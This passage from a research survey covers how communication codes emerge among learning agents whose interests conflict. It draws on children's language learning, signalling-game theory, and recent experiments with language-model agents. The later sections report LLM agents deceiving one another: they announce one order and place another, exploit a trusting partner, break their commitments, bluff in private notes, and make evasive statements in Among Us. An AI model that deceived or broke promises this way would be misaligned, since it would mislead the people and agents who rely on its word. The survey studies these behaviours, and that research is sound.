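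In their game, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends a message to a listener, who cannot see the goal but has to walk to it. The observer sees only the message and the listener's moves. Suppose the message is 0011, the grid is four squares by four, and the listener moves right, right and up. If the listener wasted no moves, it must have finished in one of the two right-hand columns and one of the top three rows. That leaves 6 of the 16 squares as possible goals, and each further use of 0011 can rule out more.

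Cope and McBurney assume that the speaker and listener cooperate with each other, though neither does anything for the observer's benefit. The observer could tolerate some lying. If the speaker used 0011 to send the listener to the wrong square and the listener believed it, the listener would still walk to the square 0011 usually means, and the observer would still learn that meaning. But the observer can learn only from listeners who act on messages, and in a community of babblers no listener would.

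A child who overhears a language benefits from the cooperation of earlier generations. They have already agreed on the code, so the child only needs to discover it, whereas two independent learners have nobody to overhear.

### Children who had no language to join

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* that new languages arise spontaneously in communities without a shared one. The best-documented example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived in hearing families and had little contact with one another. A special school in Managua took in about 50 deaf children in 1977, and by 1983 the city's schools had more than 400 deaf pupils. Teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish. The pupils gestured to one another in the playground and on the buses, and within a few years they had a common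 system of signs.

Younger children who joined the school learned this system and made it more regular. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, studied how signers use space, for example by making two signs in the same place to show that both concern the same person. Signers who arrived later and at a young age did this more systematically than those who arrived first. Senghas and Coppola concluded that the changes came from children aged ten and under.

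*Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) looked at how signers described movement, such as a character rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in one movement. The first group of deaf signers mostly did the same, but later groups usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful in a language because people can recombine them to describe other events.

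No adult taught these children the language, because no adult knew it. They communicated mostly with other children, who were unrelated to them and probably competed and teased as schoolchildren do. So a language can form without caregivers who already know it. But the pupils started with much more in common than two untrained programs do. They could point and follow one another's gaze, they knew the same everyday world, and they had seen the gestures that hearing Nicaraguans use. Many also brought homesigns, the gestures that deaf children develop to communicate with hearing relatives. The pupils had plenty of partners and strong reasons to be understood. They had also spent their early years with caregivers, so the case does not show what children would do without any early cooperation.

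Homesigns show, conversely, that a well-meaning partner may not be enough for a shared language. In *Successful Communication Does Not Drive Language Development* (2017), Carrigan and Coppola tested how well the mothers of deaf Nicaraguan adults understood their children's homesigned descriptions of events. The mothers understood these less well than their hearing children's spoken descriptions of the same events. They also understood them less well than deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners. The families had lived together for decades and had strong reasons to communicate, but the mothers still hadn't fully learned their children's homesigns.

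At school, deaf children had partners who also had to rely on the signs, whereas a hearing mother could keep speaking Spanish to everyone else. She could also guess from the situation much of what her child wanted. In terms of the 70:30 game, she had a fairly good default, so she had less to gain from learning the code.

### Whether cooperation has to come first

The closest evidence about the order of events again concerns responsiveness. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes a study in which infants of two and five months played with a caregiver and then with an experimenter who stopped responding. Infants with more responsive caregivers had a stronger expectation that their sounds would affect strangers. A child's first partners may therefore influence how readily the child uses its voice to communicate with others. But this is a correlation, and the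 caregivers differed in how often they responded, not in how honest they were.

The order may also matter less than the argument implies when a learner has several partners. The four-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment could discount the inaccurate speaker because they had another to listen to. A child who meets one unreliable speaker early can check that speaker's words against everyone else's, which two agents that talk only to each other cannot do.

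Cooperative partners clearly help children to learn, but the experiments mostly show the value of prompt responses and shared attention, which are only part of cooperation. Tseltal children learn to speak without frequent teaching by caregivers, and the Nicaraguan pupils developed a language without caregivers who already knew it, so neither is necessary. Some cooperation probably is necessary, if only among the people a child overhears, since no known community of children has learned a language without it. It is still a conjecture that cooperation must come before deception, because children almost always experience cooperation first, which leaves few cases for comparison.

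## Ways to give learning agents a reliable start

Researchers can choose whether an artificial agent meets honest or deceptive speakers first, which they can't do for a child. They can also change how much a sender loses by lying, which few parents could do for everyone their child meets.

### Shared rewards first, conflict later

In the argument about early conflict, the sender learns to mislead while the receiver is still working out what the messages mean. Shared rewards during that period would remove the sender's reason to mislead. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes training rewards in which a single parameter sets how much an agent cares about others. For two agents, such a reward could be

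(1 − k) × own reward + k × the other agent's reward.

At k = ½ both agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide. A cooperative-first schedule would start there and lower k to 0 once the agents shared a code.

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender's ideal action is then θ + (1 − k)b and the receiver's is θ + kb, so the bias between them is (1 − 2k)b. With b = 0.1, the agents can use up to seven messages at k = 0.45, three at k = 0.25 and two at k = 0. As k falls to 0 and the conflict grows, their code has to become coarser, but it never has to disappear. The cooperative start doesn't raise the final limit of two messages. At best it makes the agents more likely to end up with the two-message code instead of babbling.

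The change is more abrupt in the 70:30 game. In a conflict round, one agent wins exactly when the other loses, so as soon as k drops below ½, the sender does best to mislead in every conflict round. A better schedule for this game would keep the rewards fixed and slowly raise the share of conflict rounds, because an established code can tolerate more of them than a new one. But once conflict rounds make up more than a quarter of the total, even a code that is 90% accurate fails, and the schedule will only have delayed babbling.

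No published experiment appears to have tried such a schedule on a learned code while both agents kept learning. The nearest evidence is about actions rather than signals. According to *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), shared rewards help learning agents reach the better outcome in a Stag Hunt. The payoffs of Artemis and Calliope suggest why. If each got the average of their two payoffs, Artemis would need only a 3/8 chance of Calliope joining her, instead of 7/8, for hunting stag to make sense.

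*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with selfish agents and lowers their self-interest step by step until they cooperate. Running the same steps in reverse would test whether early cooperation has lasting effects. If it does, agents that start by sharing rewards should keep cooperating at levels of self-interest where the agents that started selfish did not yet cooperate.

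Early training can also leave bad habits. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents built on language models through increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a public goods game fell by 27.4%. Games in which each player's best choice is to defect seemed to teach the agents "learned pessimism". Shared rewards don't reliably produce cooperative habits either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that a model trained on a collective reward chose the stag, the cooperative option in a Stag Hunt, less and less often after step 100.

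Shared rewards also require someone to control both agents' training. Two companies that train their agents separately would first have to agree on a schedule.

### A partner that already knows the language

Two agents that are both new to a language have little to gain from each other at first, because each responds only weakly to the other. A listener that already knows the language and has a fixed policy responds fully from the first round and never learns to ignore the sender.

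Stöpler and colleagues tried to teach a language model English this way. The speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary. A frozen listener model sees only the summary and answers a question about the passage, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one. Before any training, the researchers checked that the reward favoured good English. The listener's answers got steadily worse as the researchers scrambled the words or cut more of the text, though removing very common words such as "the" made the answers only slightly worse.

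The training mostly failed. In four runs with a speaker that started from scratch, the reward never rose and the output degenerated into nonsense, even though the speaker also practised predicting ordinary text. A speaker that already knew English earned more reward, but its summaries grew longer and closer to the original passage. With a strong penalty for length, it dropped function words and wrote in a telegraphic style. Its grammar did not improve under any condition. The second experiment lasted only 240 training steps, so longer training might do better, but a single score for each summary gives the speaker very little information about which words were wrong.

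Success also does not always mean that agents understand each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents play a Lewis game from separate environments, sharing only the signal and the reward. They can learn to coordinate without interpreting the signals in the same way.

Freezing a listener doesn't protect it when interests conflict, because it keeps believing a speaker that exploits it. The caregiver in the argument is mainly an honest speaker, and designers could build one by fixing a speaker's policy in advance. A listener would then have reliable messages to learn from, but it would still have to learn which later speakers to trust.

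### Asking again

The receiver in a Lewis game can't reply to the sender, so it can't ask what a signal meant. Nikolaus (2024) let the receiver reply in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*. The sender sees one of 256 possible objects and describes it in ten symbols, each with two possible values. The receiver has to pick this object out of a pair. Noise replaces some of the symbols with a marker that the receiver can recognise. After each symbol, the receiver sends back one of two feedback symbols. Neither the sender's symbols nor the feedback symbols have any meaning at the start.

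Without noise, pairs with and without feedback both identified nearly all objects, including objects they had not seen in training. With noise, the pairs with feedback did better at every noise level, and their advantage grew until noise replaced 70% of the symbols. The results were similar for objects in photographs.

However, the receivers did not use the feedback to ask for repeats. Nikolaus found almost no correlation between the feedback and whether the last symbol had been lost. Receivers tended to echo the symbol they had just received, and they also seemed to give the sender information about the two candidate objects. Receivers trained with an added term that pushed them to report only the noise did worse than those that developed their own use for the feedback channel, but still better than those without a channel.

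Feedback gives the agents something to learn from besides the final reward, but Nikolaus tested it only with shared interests. For a rough estimate of what it might do under conflict, suppose the receiver in the 70:30 game can ask the sender to repeat itself, and a sender with a young code (q = 0.75) makes its mistakes independently each time. A receiver that asks for three messages and follows the majority raises q to 0.84. With conflict in a fifth of rounds, its accuracy rises from 65% to just under 71%, barely enough to make listening worthwhile. Repetition also helps the receiver decode lies more accurately, so no number of repeats can take its accuracy above 80%.

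### A penalty for detected lies

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) points out that lies in cheap-talk games carry no penalty and cannot be detected. Penalizing lies and making them detectable would directly reduce the sender's incentive to mislead.

Suppose the agents in the 70:30 game have a perfect code and the receiver follows it. In a conflict round, a lie earns the sender 1 and the truth earns it nothing. An inspector detects each lie with probability d and fines the sender F. If the inspection comes after the receiver has acted, a lie is worth 1 − dF, so lying gains the sender nothing once d reaches 1/F. If the inspection comes first and the receiver learns the result, a detected lie also loses its payoff of 1. A lie is then worth (1 − d) − dF, and lying gains the sender nothing once d reaches 1/(1 + F).

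| Fine F | Detection needed, inspection after the act | Detection needed, inspection before the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 11% | 10% |

A large fine can therefore make up for a weak detector. But an inspector may not be able to tell a beginner's mistake from a lie. With a fine of 4 and a detection rate of 25%, the sender loses an average of 1 for every wrong message. Even if the agents' interests never conflicted, a sender with a new code would lose 0.25 per round to fines. The code raises its reward only from 0.70 to 0.75, so it would do better to stay silent if it could. Talking becomes worthwhile only when q is above 0.85, so fines should start after the agents have established a code.

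The inspector must also know what the messages mean. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) compare this kind of penalty, a lying penalty, with a deception penalty, which can be applied without knowing what the messages mean. Their sender wants the receiver's estimate of the state to be high. The lying penalty grows with the distance between the sender's report and the report that the language prescribes, while the deception penalty grows with the distance between what the sender believes and what the receiver comes to believe.

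Their formulas can be used to compare the two penalties when the language is poor. Suppose the state has a variance of 1, the sender knows the state exactly, and the language adds random variation of the same size to a literal report. If both penalties have weight 1, the receiver's uncertainty (its variance) falls by 72%, and the sender exaggerates by 0.62 on average. Raising the lying penalty to 10 cuts the average exaggeration to 0.05, but uncertainty then falls by only 52% because the sender repeats the language's flaws. If the deception penalty is raised to 10 instead, the average exaggeration is 0.91 and uncertainty falls by 99%. The average exaggeration doesn't add to the receiver's uncertainty, because the receiver knows it and subtracts it.

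Designers could apply a deception penalty before the agents share a code, if they can see both the state and the receiver's action. But a sender penalized whenever the receiver acts wrongly has almost the same incentives as one that shares the receiver's reward. Bertomeu and Cheynel give common goals and joint ownership as examples of deception costs.

### Detection without a penalty

Detection alone is less dependable. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* finds that a sender lies more as detection improves and that weak detection leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. In the earlier example, the prosecutor commits in advance to a policy for reporting guilt. If the judge detects half of all false reports, the prosecutor can report guilt for six sevenths of innocent defendants instead of three sevenths, and just as many innocent people are convicted as before. Detection helps the judge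 only when it catches more than four false reports in seven, because the prosecutor is then already accusing everybody and cannot compensate by lying more.

A very good lie detector can also fail to keep the sender honest. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a Crawford–Sobel game in which each message has a fixed, precise meaning. Fully honest reporting is possible for biases up to ¼, but only if detection is perfect or its probability lies in a middle range. Otherwise the sender may want to be caught. Suppose the bias is 0.1, the detector catches 99% of lies, and the receiver responds to any detected lie with action 1. In state 0.9 the sender wants action 1, but the truth would get it only 0.9, a loss of 0.01. If it claims that the state is 0.15, it nearly always gets 1, and its expected loss is about 0.007. Balbuzanov shows that allowing vague messages solves this problem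 for all sufficiently high detection rates.

### Paying to be believed

A signal can also be credible because it costs something to send. Garrido-Merchán characterises costly signalling by a cost that differs between types of sender, but the cost can be the same for everyone if the benefits differ. Suppose, in the version of Sally's application where the demanding job is worth 2 to her whatever her ability, that applying for it costs her 1.5. If her ability is high, the other job is worth nothing to her, so she applies and gains 0.5. If her ability is low, applying would still gain her only 0.5, while the other job gives her 1 at no cost, so she doesn't apply. Rayco now gives her the right job every time.

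*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) argues for this general view of honest signals, and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* supports it with an experiment with human participants.

Costly signals might also help agents settle what each signal means. "Swordfish" and "sauerkraut" are interchangeable if neither lowers Sally's payoff, but if only one does, only a high-ability Sally has reason to use that one. Independent learners would first have to keep using the signal through the early rounds. Sally loses 1.5 each time she sends it until Rayco responds to it, and the agents of Lőrincz and colleagues stopped talking over much smaller losses.

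Disclosure solves the problems of having no shared language and of unreliable signals, because a receiver that sees the state for itself doesn't need a code or have to trust the sender. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts cheap talk with "persuasion" games, in which a sender can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie.

### Whether trusting agents are easy to exploit

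Agents that have only met cooperators may be poorly prepared for agents that don't cooperate. In one *SocialJax* (2025) game, when most of the group were cooperators, agents trained on their own reward earned more than agents trained on a common reward.

An urn learner shows how trust can become entrenched. Suppose honest training has left the receiver's urn for m2 with 270 a2 balls and one a1 ball. The sender then begins to use m2 only in s1, where a1 is the right act. On average, the receiver needs to hear m2 about 1,900 more times before it is as likely to do a1 as a2, and it loses nearly 1,700 of those rounds. Learning rules that forget would adapt faster.

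Agents can also start with a built-in defence against broken agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but benefit from joint plans. The agents used a fixed protocol to agree on contracts about the next turn. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. When contracts were not binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

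Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Some stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract, and others also tried to reduce that player's chance of winning. Both responses cut the contract breakers' advantage, and when most players used the harsher one, constant contract breakers won less often than the others. An agent that learned when to break contracts against six players using the harsher response kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. It usually waited until late in the game to break one, and it still won slightly more often than the other six did.

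The defence has no downside among honest partners, because the agents behave exactly like trusting ones until somebody breaks a contract. But it requires knowing who broke the contract and having a clear record of what the contract said. Two agents without a shared code have no such record. Punishing others can also reduce the punisher's own reward, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it.

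Honesty can spread even when most agents start out deceptive. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulated 3,000 agents that signalled how aggressive they were, and 85% of them signalled falsely at first. Fights revealed how aggressive they really were, and winners took more from losers that had lied. Deception died out when this punishment was severe, but some remained when it was milder. This result counts against the idea that cooperation must always come before deception. But the signals had fixed meanings, so the simulation doesn't show that agents could develop a shared code under those conditions.

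### Codes that fail with strangers

A reliable start with one partner may also produce a code that no one else understands. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. Each pair's choice among the nine is arbitrary, so when agents from different pairs meet, their expected reward is only 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward.

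Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. It maximises

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a relabelling chosen at random from those that leave the game unchanged. Each agent therefore has to do well with a partner that might have broken the ties differently.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about them. Agents scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners, whether or not they used Other-Play. When separately trained agents played together, Other-Play raised the average score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents with an extra training task, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained without it.

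Other-Play doesn't help in the basic Lewis game, because it helps agents avoid arbitrary conventions, and a language with interchangeable symbols needs at least one. Relabelling turns each of the two perfect codes into the other, so either code averages ½ across the relabelled partners, the same as babbling.

Other-Play requires knowing a game's symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive results without using symmetries by training a series of agents simultaneously, each learning to play with the one below it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that two agents can both follow Other-Play perfectly and still fail to coordinate. In a lever game with two rounds, a pair that matched in the first round can match again if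 both repeat their choice or if both switch. Relabelling the levers doesn't rule out either rule, so an agent that repeats can be paired with one that switches, and they will fail to match.

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past messages as if a random player had sent them. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who sees a red or blue card, and Bob, who has to name its colour. A correct answer wins $5. Alice can send "1" or "2" for free or pay $1 to show Bob the card. If Bob is a stranger, sending a number earns $2.50 on average and showing the card earns $4 after the $1 fee, so she should show it. Agents can then use this cautious policy as a shared starting point for a richer one.

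A rule that makes agents cautious can also keep them from building a convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a similar game. The models often relied on an arbitrary signal that each treated as natural. When they shared a written rule against arbitrary conventions, they paid for disclosure instead. But in games that gave them time to establish a convention, the same rule led them to keep making the safe choice, and they never established one.

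### Which methods have faced conflicting interests

Most research on learned codes gives the agents identical rewards. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found only a few studies with partly individual rewards and just one with purely competitive agents. The table separates tests on learned codes from tests where the signals already had meanings or the agents acted without signaling.

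| Method | Learned code, shared interests | Learned code, conflicting interests | Fixed meanings or actions only, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rewards before conflict | Shared rewards only | Conflict added late, but listeners could not adapt | Shared rewards in social dilemmas |
| Fluent listener | Tested on English, not on a new code | No known test | No known test |
| Feedback from the receiver | Nikolaus | No known test | No known test |
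| Fines and lie detection | No known test | No known test | Theory |
| Costly signals | Penalties for talking, which hindered codes | No known test | Experiments with people |
| Memory and sanctions | Not needed | Wang and Steels | Kramár and colleagues; Clark and Kimbrough |
| Binding agreements | Not needed | No known test | Kramár and colleagues |
| Other-Play and off-belief learning | Hanabi | No known test | No known test |

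Only Wang and Steels's tit-for-tat agents used a method from this list to protect themselves from deception while they were building a code. Their rule for dealing with cheats was built in, so it is still unknown whether independent learners could learn such a rule quickly enough to prevent deception from ruining a new code.

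## Agents that begin with human language

Language models learn from a huge amount of human text before they interact with another agent. Two of them can start a game without first developing a code, because both already use "six stone" with the same meaning. In the job application from the first section, this would be like Rayco understanding Sally from her first word.

Agents that share a vocabulary still face two problems. They have to work out what they have settled in a particular conversation, which Clark and Brennan call grounding. And a listener that understands a claim perfectly may have no reason to believe it.

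### Sharing wood, stone and gold

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies a game in which both problems arise. In every round, two agents buy from a common supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a limited budget and three private projects, which turn certain combinations of resources into points. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Before ordering, each can send the other up to five non-binding messages. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own points over four rounds.

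In one scenario, Agent A's best project needs 5 stone and 1 wood, and Agent B's needs 1 stone and 5 wood. Each project earns 9 points per run. Either agent could run its project twice and earn 18 points if it had the supply to itself, but there isn't enough for both to do so, which would take 12 stone and 12 wood. The most they can earn together is 19 points, about half of the 36 they would earn if each had the full supply. Yao and colleagues used this ratio to set the level of conflict, with values of about 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0.

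They ran 720 games with three non-flagship models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each with itself and with the other two. For comparison, some same-model pairs played without talking. Joint efficiency in the table is the pair's points as a share of the most it could have earned.

| Compatibility of goals | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Rounds within supply, silent | Rounds within supply, talking |
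|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Almost all of the gain came from keeping orders within the supply. Dividing efficiency by the share of valid rounds gives a rough estimate of how well pairs did when their orders stayed within the supply. Under the greatest conflict, this was about 83% without talk and 91% with it.

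Pairs that talked still reached the best joint outcome in only 33% of rounds when their goals conflicted most, and in 70% when their goals were fully compatible. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model could solve on the first attempt when it saw both agents' projects, so weak reasoning doesn't explain these results.

When the agents' goals conflict, however, a missed optimum is poor evidence that they misunderstood each other. In the scenario above, the pair can reach 19 points in two ways, with 18 for A and 1 for B, or 7 for A and 12 for B. If each runs its best project once, they get 9 each. Either optimum would leave one agent with fewer points than that, so it would need its partner to make up the loss in a later round, and agents almost never took turns like this. The optima that pairs missed when their goals were compatible are better evidence of a failure to coordinate,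 as are the excessive orders, which left both agents with nothing.

### How agreements broke down

Yao and colleagues describe four failures, one of which was a lack of shared history. When one agent lost its memory after every round, the share of optimal rounds fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Sonnet did slightly better. But memory could also hurt, because agents clung to early choices. When a pair's orders fitted the supply but fell short of the optimum, the pair repeated them 41% of the time if both agents kept their memories and 16% if one did not. Agents also fell back on asking for equal amounts of a shared resource. They did this in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds missed the optimum.

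In the remaining failure, agents settled on a plan and then did something else. An AI model that labelled the transcripts marked a broken commitment in 17% of all rounds and 42% of rounds with excessive orders.

In one example from the scenario above, agent B proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. A accepted and ordered that amount. B then recalculated its order, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered 10. Together they had asked for 12 wood, so both got nothing instead of 9 points. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" because B never mentioned its own offer in its private notes at that moment. But B did assume in those notes that A took some stone "as discussed", so it had not lost the whole conversation. A lapse is hard to tell from a betrayal here, and Yao and colleagues leave separating them to future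 work.

Sometimes the same label meant different things to the two agents. Each had a project labelled "project_c", but the projects had different requirements, and in one game each agent insisted that the other had the rules wrong. Knowing English did not help, because the game had invented the label, and neither agent asked whether they were talking about the same thing.

In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, showing both agents all the projects in advance cut the share of rounds in which they understood the situation in incompatible ways from 37.5% to 1.0%. The rate of broken commitments barely changed (14.8% to 13.8%), and the pairs reached the optimum no more often.

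### Whether the content of messages matters

Messages can change agents' behaviour even if no agent uses their content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* describes 19,200 pairs of small open models playing ten rounds of one of four games. Some pairs exchanged a single sentence before each round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Agents with messages also cooperated more and earned more. The effect held in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and reversed in five.

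Much of the improvement came from making agents less likely to change their action after every round. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents built on the model Qwen 2.5 did this, even in a game where one action is always better. An agent choosing at random would change at most half the time.

To isolate the effect of a message's content, the researchers kept the history of play fixed and replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text. In Qwen, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, and the irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4. When the irrelevant text was presented as the partner's words, switching rose by 8.2 points, so the model responded to what its partner seemed to be saying. In another model, Falcon, irrelevant text had as much effect as the real message.

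The agents also interpreted messages in light of their partner's recent behaviour. In a third model, Gemma, selfish messages made switching more likely than cooperative messages did if the partner had just cooperated, but less likely if it had just defected. In an earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) told agents that messages were not binding and to interpret them cautiously. Messages still made cooperation steadier in most of the cases they tested.

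### Broken promises, exaggeration and evasion

Models that have learned the concept of a promise from human language don't reliably keep promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in single encounters and found that they departed from publicly announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke.

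In *When Agents Lie*, the models wrote their own announcements, and how often they broke their commitments depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 62% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%.

False announcements did not always deceive the other agents. In the Diners game, five agents split a restaurant bill. Each agent earns more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but they earn 3 each if all order the cheap meal and only 2 each if all order the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents almost always announced "expensive" and then ordered the cheap meal, earning 2.99 each.

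*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as senders in the Crawford–Sobel game. With a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium has two coarse messages, which carry 18% of the information about the state. The models' messages carried about 82%. The models typically reported the state plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a state of 0.50. Instructions that stressed honesty made almost no difference.

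Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models are not inclined to be strategically vague. When the researchers told the newer models how many intervals the equilibrium has, several could state the correct intervals. But adding the bias is also the best policy for a sender that expects the receiver to take the number literally. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that had learned to subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. The results show that the models reveal a lot, but are not good evidence that the models are habitually honest.

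*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* examines a case of nearly pure conflict, using 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all built on Llama 3.2. An AI classifier labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as evasive and 2.2% as false. Evasive language was more common in games where the players voted more people out, though those games also contained more talk. Neither the type of deception nor the amount of discussion predicted which side won. The classifier also found evasive language among innocent players, so some of what it counted as deception may have been ordinary vagueness.

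### Doubting a speaker and trusting again

Psychologists call the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance, and *Under the Influence* (2026) applies the term to language models. Of the studies covered here, *When Agents Lie* tests this capacity most clearly, in its mixed groups. When four Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, a lone Llama agent ordered it too, and the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 per round on average and the Claude agents 2.62. Among GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37.

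These gaps lasted for all ten rounds. After each round, every agent saw what the others had ordered and rated how much it trusted each of them, and its next prompt included those ratings. Llama still kept cooperating, much as three-year-olds kept believing an adult who misled them about a sticker. It did even worse when it spoke last and had heard more announcements.

Claude and GPT doubted each other from the start. In the first round, they announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their average trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. So trust can recover after deception, but these agents risked nothing by trusting again, because they ordered the expensive meal throughout and always earned 2.

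This also departs from the argument about early conflict, in which an ignored sender's messages become uninformative, because here they drifted towards the truth. The drift may reflect a weak default of honesty, although the repeated request for trust ratings could have encouraged it.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents pay to check one another. Four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part, and it dies if it submits a wrong password. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it either reliable or unreliable. The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

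| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as cautious as it would be with a stranger, while Sonnet checked no more than if its partner had always been right. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures, mostly because the game kills an agent at random whenever nobody submits a password.

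Chen also compared two failures at the start with two failures after three reliable games, which roughly tests whether a good beginning protects trust. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at the unreliable partner after a bad start and 39% after a good one. The figures were 21% and 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% and 92% for GPT-5.1. The later failures were also more recent, which may explain some of the differences, and each condition had only ten runs. The partner made mistakes but never lied, so the experiment provides little evidence about deception.

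In a game run by Yao and colleagues, an agent that had been misled responded differently. It kept using the channel, but to mislead its partner. The partner had promised to concentrate on silicon and then bought fibre, and the agent wrote "They lied to me!" in its private notes. In its next message, the agent said it was leaning towards fibre, but it ordered 9 silicon. The partner had told the truth this time and ordered 5, so together they exceeded the supply. The agent might not have bluffed unprompted, since the instructions included a sample private note with the words "I should bluff".

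### New conventions

Language models can agree on new names as well as use old ones. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the standard simple simulation. Conventions among 24 agents varied in how easily a minority could overturn them. In one run, six agents that refused to change converted all the others within 162 interactions. A minority of 20% was enough with some models, but no minority that the researchers tried could overturn the convention with two others.

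A naming game gives agents one explicit goal, which is to match each other. Agents seem less inclined to develop shorthand during an ordinary conversation. People who repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other soon use fewer words. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), GPT-5 agents shortened their descriptions much less, and succeeded without developing wording particular to their partner. Training can change this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) rewarded models for being understood in few words. Over a series of games with people, one of these models cut the length of its messages by 29% while its success rose by 27%.

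As the title of *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions -- just not with each other* (2026) suggests, a convention that two models develop may be no use to a human partner, even though all three started with the same English.

### Why talk helps these agents

In Cao and colleagues' bargaining game, self-interested agents did no better with untrained symbols than in silence. In Yao and colleagues' game, talking more than tripled the pairs' efficiency under the greatest conflict. Some of the difference probably comes from the games. Excessive orders in Yao and colleagues' game leave both agents with nothing, so each has good reason to tell the other what it will buy. Untrained symbols also helped self-interested bargainers when the rules required both to name the same division.

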